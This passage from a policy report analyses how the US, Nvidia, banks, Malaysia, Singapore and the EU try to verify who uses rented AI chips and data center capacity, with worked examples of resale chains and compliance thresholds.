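Providers can reasonably verify the identity and ultimate parent of their large direct customers. The November limit makes this easier because it applies to the number of chips, which the provider knows exactly. Since it takes 95 eight-chip H100 servers to exceed the limit, a provider could do quick checks on customers renting a single server, keep a safety margin in case it misjudged some of them, and investigate anyone renting dozens. It would also have to look for one company behind many small accounts by comparing payers, contact details and network addresses. Banks similarly look for customers who split large deposits to avoid reports.

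A provider could assume that restricted companies are using any resold capacity whose users it cannot identify. If the Singapore reseller rented 760 H100s and refused to name its customers' parents, the Japanese operator would treat itself as over the limit and refuse the contract or apply for a license. If the reseller supplied evidence for 500 of the chips, only the other 260 would count toward the limit. This would give the reseller a reason to disclose its customers, and the operator would not have to prove that anyone was hiding something. It would hurt honest resellers with many small customers unless an independent auditor could confirm their figures.

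Requiring cloud providers to find out what every job is for would work badly, because they would have to either inspect confidential data they may not understand or collect statements they couldn't test. The November rule comes close to such a requirement in its exception for recommender systems and its coverage of customers who train models for a restricted company. The Senate bill could create the same problem if BIS based regulations on the bill's examples of dangerous uses. A provider could report that 5,000 chips were training something large, but finding out whether the result would help someone make a biological weapon requires testing the model, which its developer or the government should do.

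BIS could still ask providers to report unusual patterns, such as a new company with no public presence suddenly renting thousands of chips, but its staff would have to read the reports. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the agency would need seven full-time employees to write the regulations under the House bill, process license applications and find unlicensed exporters. Seven people could follow up a few serious cases but could not check the users of every large data center in the world.

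The present standard also discourages providers from monitoring customers, because many of a provider's duties depend on what it knows, and each extra monitoring tool can reveal facts that BIS may later hold against it. BIS forbids deliberate blindness, but a provider that sells privacy as part of its service has an innocent reason not to look. A rule that named the checks required for customers of each size, and protected providers that carried them out honestly, would remove much of the incentive not to monitor. BIS has not included such protection in the November 2026 rule.

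## Checks demanded by Nvidia, banks, Malaysia and Singapore

Data center operators in Southeast Asia were answering questions about their users before BIS required them to. By the summer of 2026, Nvidia was inspecting its customers' buildings, and some bankers were avoiding loans that would give Chinese companies access to advanced chips. After BIS announced the November 2026 rule, more banks began asking about users, and the Malaysian government told operators whom to avoid.

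### Nvidia's list of approved buyers

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had more than halved the number of Asian customers allowed to buy its AI chips. *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown*, Reuters' summary in the Business Times, describes a "white list" of companies that had passed tougher checks. Over several months, Nvidia's staff had visited data centers, verified contracts and interviewed end users, mainly in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Nair reports in *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports* that more than half of Nvidia's previous customers failed the first review. Many were neoclouds, young cloud providers that buy Nvidia chips mainly to rent them out. Companies that failed could reapply after making changes. The Financial Times relied on three unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately confirm their account.

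These checks differ from an ordinary site visit because they include interviews. In the earlier example, visiting the Japanese hall and reading its contracts would lead Nvidia only to the reseller in Singapore. By interviewing the reseller's customers, Nvidia might learn about the client in Shenzhen. But it has no contract with those customers and needs the operator and the reseller to introduce them, so a dishonest reseller could present one genuine Singaporean company and leave out the rest.

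Nvidia can also lose a sale because of the interviews. Since November 2026, if an interview reveals that a data center has a large Chinese user, Nvidia may need a license for its next delivery there.

Nvidia also had a strong reason to approve buyers. It booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72 percent more than the year before, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. It probably dropped so many customers anyway because of pressure from Washington, as the Financial Times reported. The newspaper added that the Commerce Department had provided oversight and political backing. But the reported cut is in the number of customers, so shipments may have changed little if Nvidia removed dozens of small neoclouds and kept its largest buyers.

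An honest operator could also lose its place on Nvidia's white list. According to *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026), Nvidia has not published what a rejected company must do to get back on the list. An operator that cannot document a minority shareholder's background would have to guess whether to buy out the shareholder, find more documents or give up.

### The 51 percent condition

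In November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had also told cloud providers to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies. Five people described the condition to the newspaper, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's sales force and regional teams told providers about it orally, and it applied only to new contracts. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the teams passed it on over the summer and that it covers customers worldwide.

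It is not clear how binding the condition is. World Journal's *Nvidia被指要夥伴「去中化」 中企客戶比重不能逾半* cites a report by The Information that the instruction is so far only guidance. An operator with nothing in writing cannot easily tell whether it would lose its next delivery if it missed the target.

Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* quotes a company statement that US policy encourages cloud providers to build on American infrastructure and "to win business everywhere they can", which is hard to reconcile with a cap on Chinese customers. A spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry said she was not aware of the report, but that China hoped for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for companies from all countries.

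Operators complained that they could not find enough other customers. A Singapore-based company told the Financial Times that finding them was difficult outside the United States, and that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt business". Analysts estimate that Chinese demand accounts for 30 to 45 percent of Malaysia's data center capacity, according to The Business Times' *Maybank reviews portfolio as chip curbs hit data centres*. If so, Malaysian operators as a group would meet the condition, but those that had built a site around one Chinese tenant would struggle to do so.

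### What a share of sales can reveal

To follow the condition, operators must track how much of their business comes from Chinese customers, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* points out. They can calculate this share from invoices, and an outside accountant can check it. Nvidia can use this share to judge the risk of concealment, because an operator that would go bankrupt without its Chinese customers has more reason to hide them.

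Nvidia can't tell from a customer's billing address who uses the chips. In early 2025, its accounts attributed about 22 percent of its revenue to Singapore. Singapore minister Tan See Leng told parliament that physical deliveries there came to less than 1 percent, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties to bypass US*. He said the larger figure reflected where customers were billed. Nvidia gave the same explanation in Malay Mail's *Singapore reaffirms compliance with US export laws amid DeepSeek-Nvidia chip diversion concerns* (2025), saying that its filings report "'bill to' not 'ship to' locations". Similarly, an operator's books would list a Singapore reseller as a non-Chinese customer even if all the reseller's users were in Shenzhen.

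A share of sales can also differ from a share of chips. Suppose the Japanese operator rents 500 of its 800 H100s to a Shenzhen company and 300 to German and Korean companies, all at $2 an hour. Over a year the Shenzhen company pays about $8.8 million and the others about $5.3 million. If the operator also earns $5 million from ordinary web hosting for Japanese businesses, the Chinese share of its sales is 46 percent. The operator then meets Nvidia's condition but fails the US more-than-half test, because the Shenzhen company uses 62.5 percent of the chips.

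Rental income can also overstate how much computing power Chinese customers use. If they rented only 300 of the chips but paid $4 an hour while everyone else paid $2, they would provide 55 percent of the rental income. The operator would miss Nvidia's target even though Chinese customers rented only 4,749,600 TPP, well below the US limit of 12,000,000.

The condition also applies regardless of the data center's size. In a center with 2,000 H100s, 49 percent of the capacity is 980 chips, or about 15.5 million TPP. Its operator could meet Nvidia's condition and still need a license from BIS.

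### Questions from lenders

Banks also have reason to ask about users, because a neocloud often borrows to buy its chips and repays the loan from customers' payments. Data center companies in the Asia-Pacific region have borrowed about $49 billion since 2023, according to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*, and lenders often relied on customer contracts as security. If the United States cuts off a customer, the borrower may be unable to repay. The export regulations also forbid anyone to finance an item knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur.

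The Business Times' *Asia bankers fear US scrutiny of loans involving chips, China* reported in January 2026 that at least nine bankers had privately worried about financing remote access for Chinese users, which most of the industry then thought legal. A Western bank had already refused to lend to a Malaysian operator because of a link to China.

After BIS announced its rule on November 16, 2026, banks began to question their borrowers systematically. According to unnamed sources in *Banks Put Data Center Clients Under The Microscope On AI Chips*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, Citigroup, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three large banks, DBS, OCBC and UOB, were asking data center clients to say who was using their chips and to prove that they complied with the new rule. The banks focused particularly on neoclouds. Standard Chartered and banks operating in Singapore were also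 telling the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the financial regulator, what they found.

The banks' public statements were milder. OCBC said it had contacted customers and expected no material concerns, because the vast majority of its data center lending involved large American cloud companies. UOB said it was discussing the rules with clients. DBS said that standard loan terms already include warranties that the borrower obeys domestic and international law. Citigroup and Standard Chartered declined to comment. In Malaysia, the head of Maybank's investment bank said it would ask clients whether they could still go ahead with their financing plans.

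A bank that relies on a warranty has not verified the borrower's promise, though a borrower that breaks it may have to repay early. In their new inquiries, banks also seek evidence. The strongest evidence would be a US license, and Manoj Purush of the law firm Reed Smith says that lenders may demand one before a borrower can draw money for chips, according to The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*. That would let the bank rely on BIS's review. If a borrower says it needs no license, the bank has to judge the evidence about users itself. Purush expects operators to ask their customers to identify users and report changes in ownership or use, which would extend the bank's inquiry down the resale chain.

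Lenders to Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud, have been asking whether Nvidia chips can legally go to Indonesia and whether Zankore can rent them out from there. Zankore signed a loan facility of up to $3.1 billion in September but has not drawn on it, and the banks' efforts to bring in other lenders have stalled. Lenders have also asked whether PaleBlueDot, an American neocloud, needs a license for a site in South Korea meant to serve the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. The concern in that case is the users, because South Korea is not one of the five countries to which every shipment needs a license.

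Yet a bank may know who the user is and lend anyway if the terms protect it. GMI Cloud, an Nvidia partner, is seeking to borrow $300 million for chips in Thailand that would serve Tencent. One proposed term would require GMI to repay the whole loan early if the United States put Tencent on a restricted list. This would protect the lender against a change in the law without restricting how Tencent uses the chips.

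Banks in the region can refuse data center loans without giving up much of their lending. Data centers account for about 3 to 5 percent of lending at DBS, OCBC and UOB and 0.6 percent at Maybank, according to The Business Times' *US chip restrictions could slow AI financing*. One bank has turned down a $372 million loan for Digital Halo, whose Malaysian data center serves Alibaba, and others are reassessing $480 million in financing for Aolani, a Singapore neocloud with business from ByteDance, according to The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs*.

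But borrowers may have other sources of money. The investment bank Natixis estimates that Chinese lenders are the largest funders of China-linked data centers, ahead of Southeast Asian banks. Some lenders belong to likely users. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, financed Megaspeed through Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, which pledged its equipment as collateral, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips on Alibaba's behalf. Such a lender has no reason to object to Chinese users.

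### Malaysia's permit and its advice

In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said Washington had asked the country to monitor every shipment involving Nvidia chips, to make sure servers reached the intended data centers and did not "suddenly move to another ship". He told the Financial Times that enforcement "might sound easy, but it's not", as Malay Mail's *Malaysia to boost export controls following US scrutiny* (2025) reports.

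At that time Malaysian law gave him little to enforce. In June 2025, after reports that a Chinese company was training a language model on Nvidia hardware in Malaysia, the trade ministry said that such servers were not controlled goods under the Strategic Trade Act 2010 and that data centers could make their own commercial decisions within Malaysian law. The ministry described Malaysia as neutral on unilateral sanctions but had advised companies to follow any foreign export controls that applied to them, to avoid being sanctioned themselves, according to Malay Mail's *Miti reviewing trade compliance* (2025).

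In July 2025 the ministry began to require a permit to export high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia or move them through the country. TRT Global's *Malaysia perketat kawalan eksport cip AI berprestasi tinggi dari AS* explains that the ministry used section 12 of the same act, a "catch-all" power over unlisted goods that applies when there are reasonable grounds to believe that someone may misuse them. The ministry said it was still considering whether to add the chips to the regular list.

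The permit effectively made Malaysia an extension of US export controls, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*, but only for hardware being shipped. MIDF, a Malaysian investment bank, expected "zero impact" on the country's data centers unless they sent chips abroad, according to The Sun's *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres*. An operator in Johor could therefore rent 10,000 chips to a Shenzhen company without a permit.

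Malaysian investigators can still check for breaches of the permit rule. In November 2026 the ministry was working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any of its chips. Doing so without a permit after July 2025 would have broken Malaysian law, whatever the outcome of the American investigation into alleged smuggling.

On November 24, 2026, the ministry turned from hardware to customers, saying that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority would advise all data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies that the United States had just put on the Entity List. The ministry also warned of action against anyone found to have broken the law, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* reports. But the notice is advice, and the ministry named no penalty for ignoring it. Following it also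 takes little checking, since it covers only seven companies. Apex is on the list but its parent, Alibaba, is not, so an operator could fully follow the advice and keep Alibaba as a customer.

A data center's owner may not see its tenant's customers as its concern. The New York Times reported that the chips Speedmatrix ran for Alibaba were in a Johor data center owned by YTL Power. YTL called reports that its centers had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue" and said it supplied only space, power, cooling and connectivity. That denial does not rule out that Alibaba used the chips remotely.

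Malaysia is drafting a law that would go further by requiring operators to disclose their hyperscale customers (those using very large amounts of capacity), AI chip imports, electricity use and site locations. Officials could then compare an operator's chip imports with its electricity use, which would make large numbers of missing chips hard to hide. The disclosures would not necessarily include a hyperscale customer's own clients.

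### What Singapore requires of sellers

Singapore has distinguished more firmly between its own law and America's. Tan told parliament in February 2025 that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expected companies to take them into account where they applied.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said at a press conference in Canberra in November 2026 that he did not want Singapore to be "used and abused as a conduit" by companies evading American export controls (The Straits Times, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). A week earlier he had said he wanted businesses in Singapore to comply with other countries' export controls (The Standard, *Singapore invites US to inspect use of advanced AI chips*, 2026).

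Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act governs the transfer and brokering of sensitive goods, but it follows multilateral control regimes, not unilateral American rules. In April 2025 the trade ministry and Singapore Customs issued a joint notice, also only advisory, that companies should take active steps to comply with export controls on advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement*. The most important enforceable duty so far has been honesty. Tan said the authorities would investigate companies that used deceptive or dishonest practices to evade controls, and the Aperia prosecution rests on statements that the authorities say were false. A Singapore reseller that openly rents to a Shenzhen company does not breach that duty.

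Wong says the government tracks the few advanced chips that physically come to Singapore and knows "exactly how they are deployed" in data centers there, but that does not necessarily mean it knows who logs in to them. Singapore companies buy far more chips that they send elsewhere, and he acknowledges that the government lacks full information about where those end up.

Singapore instead offers to let American officials carry out the checks themselves. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, in The Straits Times, reports that BIS inspected goods, documents and end-use compliance at Megaspeed in June 2025. Seventeen months later the two governments were still trying to identify the end users of Megaspeed's chips. Wong said Singapore had asked the United States for information and "not all of it was forthcoming".

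### Losing supply, credit or liberty

| Check | What an operator or seller risks | Who can most easily disregard it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's audits and sales condition | Further deliveries | An operator that has all the chips it wants |
| Banks' questions | New loans, or early repayment of old ones | An operator with cash or a Chinese lender |
| Malaysia's permit | Prosecution | An operator whose chips stay in Malaysia |
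| Malaysia's advice on seven companies | No stated penalty | An operator serving other Chinese companies |
| Singapore's law on false statements | Prosecution | A seller that is open about its Chinese customers |

Nvidia's threat to stop supply takes effect fastest. In late November 2026 it told manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times article carried by CNA. Nobody outside the company seems to know whether the halt is temporary. The halt required no evidence against any particular buyer, so it affected operators with no Chinese customers as much as the rest. An executive at one cloud provider complained that there was "no guidance on execution" of the new US rule.

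A bank has the most power over a borrower before it pays out the loan. Reuters' sources say lenders may cancel signed loans that borrowers have not yet drawn if no license arrives. Once the money has been spent on chips, a bank that demands early repayment may bankrupt the borrower and be left with hardware it cannot freely sell. The bank therefore has a reason to accept a weak answer from an existing client that it would reject from a new one.

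Malaysia and Singapore can search premises and prosecute people, which Nvidia and banks cannot do. But they have used those powers against false statements and the movement of chips. An operator in Johor that already runs 800 H100s and has a Chinese lender and an open contract with a Shenzhen company could fail Nvidia's review without having to close that company's account. It would not need a Malaysian permit either as long as the servers stayed where they were, and the US license requirement would be the main legal obstacle.

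## The European Union: bans on resale and limits on monitoring

The European Union holds companies more responsible than Malaysia or Singapore do for what happens after a sale, but its rules target Russia. It has no counterpart to the US limit on renting chips to Chinese companies. The main rules are in *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2014), which the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, amends several times a year. In December 2023 the Council required exporters to prohibit resale to Russia in their contracts. In June 2024 it added checks, and in October 2025 it banned companies from renting AI computing power to Russian companies.

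### A promise not to resell

Article 12g covers exports of certain sensitive goods to buyers outside the EU. According to the text reproduced by Better Regulation, a legal information service, these include aviation goods, firearms and "common high priority items", the goods that Russia most needs for its weapons. Since March 20, 2024, exporters have had to include a contract clause that prohibits the buyer from re-exporting the goods to Russia or for use there. Sales to partner countries such as the United States, Japan and South Korea are exempt. A Dutch distributor could therefore sell 100 servers to the Japanese operator in the earlier example without the clause, but would need it for an operator in Turkey.

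The high-priority list, Annex XL, identifies goods by customs code. It includes processors (8542 31) and computer processing units (8471 50), a code that covers many servers. A machine's contents can change its code, so a supplier has to check how customs would classify each model.

The clause is stronger than the notice US suppliers must give, because the buyer makes a promise and can be penalized for breaking it. The contract must contain "adequate remedies". According to the advisory firm Baker Tilly, the European Commission wants these to include a right to terminate and a penalty large enough to deter resale. Exporters should not sell to a buyer who refuses the clause, according to European Commission guidance (2024). They must also be able to prove to their national authority that the clause is in place, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *Guidance published on no re-export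 to Russia clauses* (2024). Contracts with foreign public authorities are exempt, but according to Thomson Reuters, exporters must report them.

If the buyer breaks the promise, the exporter must tell its national authority as soon as it finds out. Article 12g requires the contract to contain remedies but does not expressly require the exporter to use them. However, an exporter that kept delivering to the same buyer could itself be taking part in evasion.

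The Commission's model clause requires more of the buyer than the law does. Under it, the Turkish operator would have to do its best to stop later resellers from supplying Russia, set up a way to detect such sales, and answer the exporter's questions within two weeks. Exporters may choose other wording, so a shorter contract with a simple ban and a penalty can also comply.

Article 12g by itself only requires the exporter to get the buyer's promise not to re-export the goods to Russia. The promise gives an honest buyer a reason to be careful and gives the exporter a claim against a dishonest one, but that claim is worth little against a shell company with no assets. The clause also concerns where the goods go, so if the Turkish operator kept the servers in Istanbul and rented them to a company in Moscow, it could argue that it had re-exported nothing.

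### Checks and foreign subsidiaries

Article 12gb, in force since December 26, 2024, requires sellers of high-priority items to assess the risk that they will end up in Russia, document the assessment and keep it up to date. Sellers must also have policies and controls to manage that risk, in proportion to their size and type of business. Companies that sell these items only within the EU or to partner countries are exempt.

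The Dutch distributor must now have a reason to believe the Turkish operator's promise. The distributor might compare the order with the operator's power supply, look up its owners and ask why a company founded last year needs 100 servers. The article does not prescribe any of these steps, so it requires a working system for checking buyers more than proof about each one. It comes closer to a duty to verify than Article 12g does, but a buyer who lies carefully could still deceive a well-organised seller. It also does not expressly require the seller to find out who will rent the servers.

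EU sanctions do not directly bind a foreign company just because an EU company owns it. Article 8a therefore requires the EU owner to make its "best efforts" to ensure that companies it owns or controls abroad do not undermine the sanctions. The effort required depends on what is feasible for the owner, given its size and above all how much control it actually has, according to *Overview of EU sanctions against Russia* (2025). The Commission expects a compliance program that covers foreign subsidiaries. Mondaq's *European Commission releases FAQs on the best effort obligation under EU sanctions* reports that an owner can be liable if it knows what a subsidiary is doing and lets it continue.

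For high-priority items, Article 12gb is stricter. The owner must "ensure" that its foreign subsidiaries carry out the same risk assessments and controls, unless it has lost control of them through no fault of its own. A distributor could not avoid the checks by selling the servers through a subsidiary in Dubai.

In July 2025, the Council added a "catch-all" for exports of advanced technology to other countries, according to VATupdate's *EU Implements 18th Sanctions Package Against Russia, Expands Trade Restrictions with Belarus* (2025). Like BIS's "is informed" letters, it lets a national authority that suspects diversion to Russia tell the exporter that it needs a license. The Council's amendments of April and July 2026 left Articles 8a, 12g and 12gb and the high-priority list unchanged. The Commission proposed another package on November 23, 2026. A summary by the Azerbaijani news agency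 Report, *EU proposes 22nd sanctions package targeting Russian banks and energy* (2026), mentions no changes to those articles or the list.

### Whether the clauses reduced diversion

The most relevant evidence, from Kyrgyzstan, is discouraging. According to *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026), Kyrgyz imports of high-priority items from the EU in the first ten months of 2025 were almost 800 percent higher than before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Kyrgyz exports of such items to Russia were 1,200 percent higher.

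Those were almost the first ten months in which the rules applied in full. The transition period for older contracts under Article 12g ended on December 20, 2024, and Article 12gb took effect six days later. Exporters were supposed to have both a signed promise and a risk assessment for these sales, but the trade remained far above its old level.

The clauses may have had an effect despite these figures. The figures compare 2025 with the years before the war, so trade might have fallen since 2024, or might have been even higher without the clauses. They also cover only one country and include all high-priority goods, not just AI servers. No published study appears to have separated the effect of the clauses from that of other sanctions, customs checks and pressure on foreign governments.

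The Council concluded that Kyrgyzstan had not done enough to stop re-exports, despite repeated requests. It banned EU sales of metalworking machines and certain communications equipment, including network switches, to the country. Like the US license requirement for five countries, the ban applies regardless of what an individual buyer promises.

In the same regulation, the Council set fuller duties for sellers of oil tankers, which Russia uses to evade limits on its oil trade. The seller must assess the risk of resale to Russia, and the buyer must supply the information needed. The contract must forbid resale to Russia and require the buyer to include the same ban, and the same duty to pass it on, in any later sale. The seller must also report the sale to its national authority, including who owns and manages the buyer.

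In return, a tanker seller that has done its checks and obtained the promises should not be liable if the buyer breaks them, provided the seller acted in good faith and had no information suggesting a plan to evade the rules. In July, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2026) repeated this protection for sellers of liquefied gas tankers. Article 12g does not expressly require its resale ban to pass from buyer to buyer in this way. Such a chain of promises would suit rented computing power too, although each promise would still depend on the company making it.

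### The ban on renting computing power to Russia

The EU dealt with rentals directly in *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2033*, which amended Article 5n to ban providing high-performance computing services, including access to graphics processors such as the H100, to the Russian government or organisations established in Russia. It also banned giving them access to AI models and to platforms for training, fine-tuning or running those models. According to the law firm Ashurst, the bans started on November 25, 2025.

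The Council was regulating services, so the ban applies whatever chips the provider uses and however small the service is. It also covers managed platforms, which the US Senate's bill on remote access leaves out. The ban extends to related brokering and financing, so an EU company may not introduce a Russian customer to a foreign cloud provider to arrange a rental, and an EU bank may not finance one.

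The EU ban depends on where the customer is established, while the US test depends on where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. The table applies the EU ban and the US limit in § 744.24 to a large data center in Frankfurt that has H100s and no other restricted customers.

| Rental | EU ban | US limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow company rents 8 chips | Banned | Below the limit |
| Turkish subsidiary of a Moscow group rents 800 for its own work | Probably allowed | License required |
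| Russian citizen rents 8 chips for a private project | Apparently not covered | Below the limit |
| Shenzhen company rents 800 chips | Not covered | License required |

A Russian citizen seems to fall outside the ban because its wording covers the government and "legal persons, entities or bodies". Elsewhere in the same regulation, the Council expressly included Russian nationals and residents in a ban on cryptocurrency services. A Moscow company could try to get around the ban by asking an employee to open an account, but the provider would then be supplying the company indirectly.

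EU companies can still ask their national authority for permission to provide these services to their own subsidiaries in Russia, according to the law firm Willkie.

### No reasonable cause to suspect

The ban covers services provided "directly or indirectly", but Article 5n does not tell a cloud provider how to find an indirect customer. If the Frankfurt provider rents 400 H100s to a reseller in Istanbul, which rents them to a company in Moscow, the provider has indirectly supplied a Russian company. Under Article 10, the provider is not liable if it did not know, and "had no reasonable cause to suspect", that it was breaking the rules.

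Mondaq reports the Commission's view that a company can use this defense only if it shows that it carried out appropriate due diligence. This has much the same effect as a duty to verify, although the EU does not list the required checks. The Frankfurt provider would want a record of who owns the reseller, how it screens customers and where people log in from. It should also ask questions if most connections come from Russian network addresses.

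The US rule presumes knowledge when a data center does not answer, but under Article 10 the provider's own conduct matters more. A Frankfurt provider that asked good questions and received convincing lies should be safe, while one whose reseller refused to answer would struggle to explain why it went ahead. Neither the ban nor the defense defines how much questioning is enough, and national authorities may judge this differently because they enforce EU sanctions separately.

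In the October 2025 regulation, the Council explained that certain payment companies do not have to establish each user's nationality or residence for every transaction, and that the company holding the customer's account has the main responsibility for checking payments. It gave no similar explanation for computing services. By analogy, the reseller would have the main responsibility because it holds the end user's account. But a Turkish reseller is generally outside EU jurisdiction, so the Frankfurt provider may be the only company the EU can punish.

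### The Dual-Use Regulation

EU law on trade with other countries, including China, requires less of exporters. Regulation 2021/821, the Dual-Use Regulation, controls goods with both civilian and military uses, and exporting listed goods outside the EU requires an authorisation. For unlisted goods, Article 4 requires an exporter to notify its national authority if it is "aware" that they are intended for certain forbidden uses, such as weapons of mass destruction or military use in a country under an arms embargo. The authority then decides whether the export needs an authorisation.

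Under Article 4, an exporter must notify the government only if it is aware of a planned use that the article covers. If a customer tells a German server company that unlisted equipment will go into a missile program, the company must report it and wait for a decision. If the customer says nothing and the company sees nothing suspicious, Article 4 does not require it to look for the real end user. Member states may extend the duty to exporters that have grounds for suspicion, so the threshold can vary within the EU.

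Even then, the article would not cover most rentals. A Chinese company training a commercial chatbot is not pursuing one of the listed uses, and renting time on a machine in Frankfurt does not send the machine abroad. It is also unclear whether the military ground applies to China, because the EU's arms embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration that may not meet the regulation's definition of an arms embargo.

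### What cloud providers can be told to watch

EU law also limits how far governments can make cloud providers monitor their customers. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, the 2022 law on online intermediaries, forbids any general requirement that providers monitor the information they transmit or store, or actively look for signs of illegal activity. The act lists cloud computing as an example of hosting, meaning the storage of information at a customer's request. Renting out processors without storage fits that definition less well, but most AI customers also keep their data and models on the provider's machines.

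The Court of Justice of the EU applied an earlier version of the ban on general monitoring in *SABAM v Netlog* (2012). A Belgian music rights society wanted a social network to filter everything its users stored, indefinitely and at its own expense, to prevent copyright infringement. The court held that EU law did not allow such an order. A rule requiring a cloud provider to inspect every customer's files for signs of Russian military work would face the same objection.

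Checking who the customer is seems compatible with the ban on general monitoring, because the provider can ask for a company registration and the owners' names without reading anything the customer stores. The Digital Services Act itself requires online marketplaces to collect traders' contact details, identity documents and payment information, and to make best efforts to assess whether the information is reliable. The EU could probably require similar checks on people who rent large numbers of chips.

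It is less clear how the ban on general monitoring applies to usage records. A duty to report any customer renting more than a fixed number of chips would require little monitoring beyond billing. A duty to analyse every customer's power use and network traffic for signs of forbidden training would come closer to actively looking for illegal activity, even if the provider never opened a file. The ban does not prevent an authority from ordering a provider to examine a particular account that the authority has reason to suspect.

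The Council could try to include a broader monitoring duty in a future sanctions regulation, which would have the same legal rank as the Digital Services Act. A court might then treat the newer and more specific rule as an exception, but it would still have to consider customers' rights to privacy and data protection. Article 8 does not cancel duties under US law. The Frankfurt provider may still need to establish for BIS who owns its customers, but it could usually do so mainly from company records, without the kind of monitoring the EU forbids.
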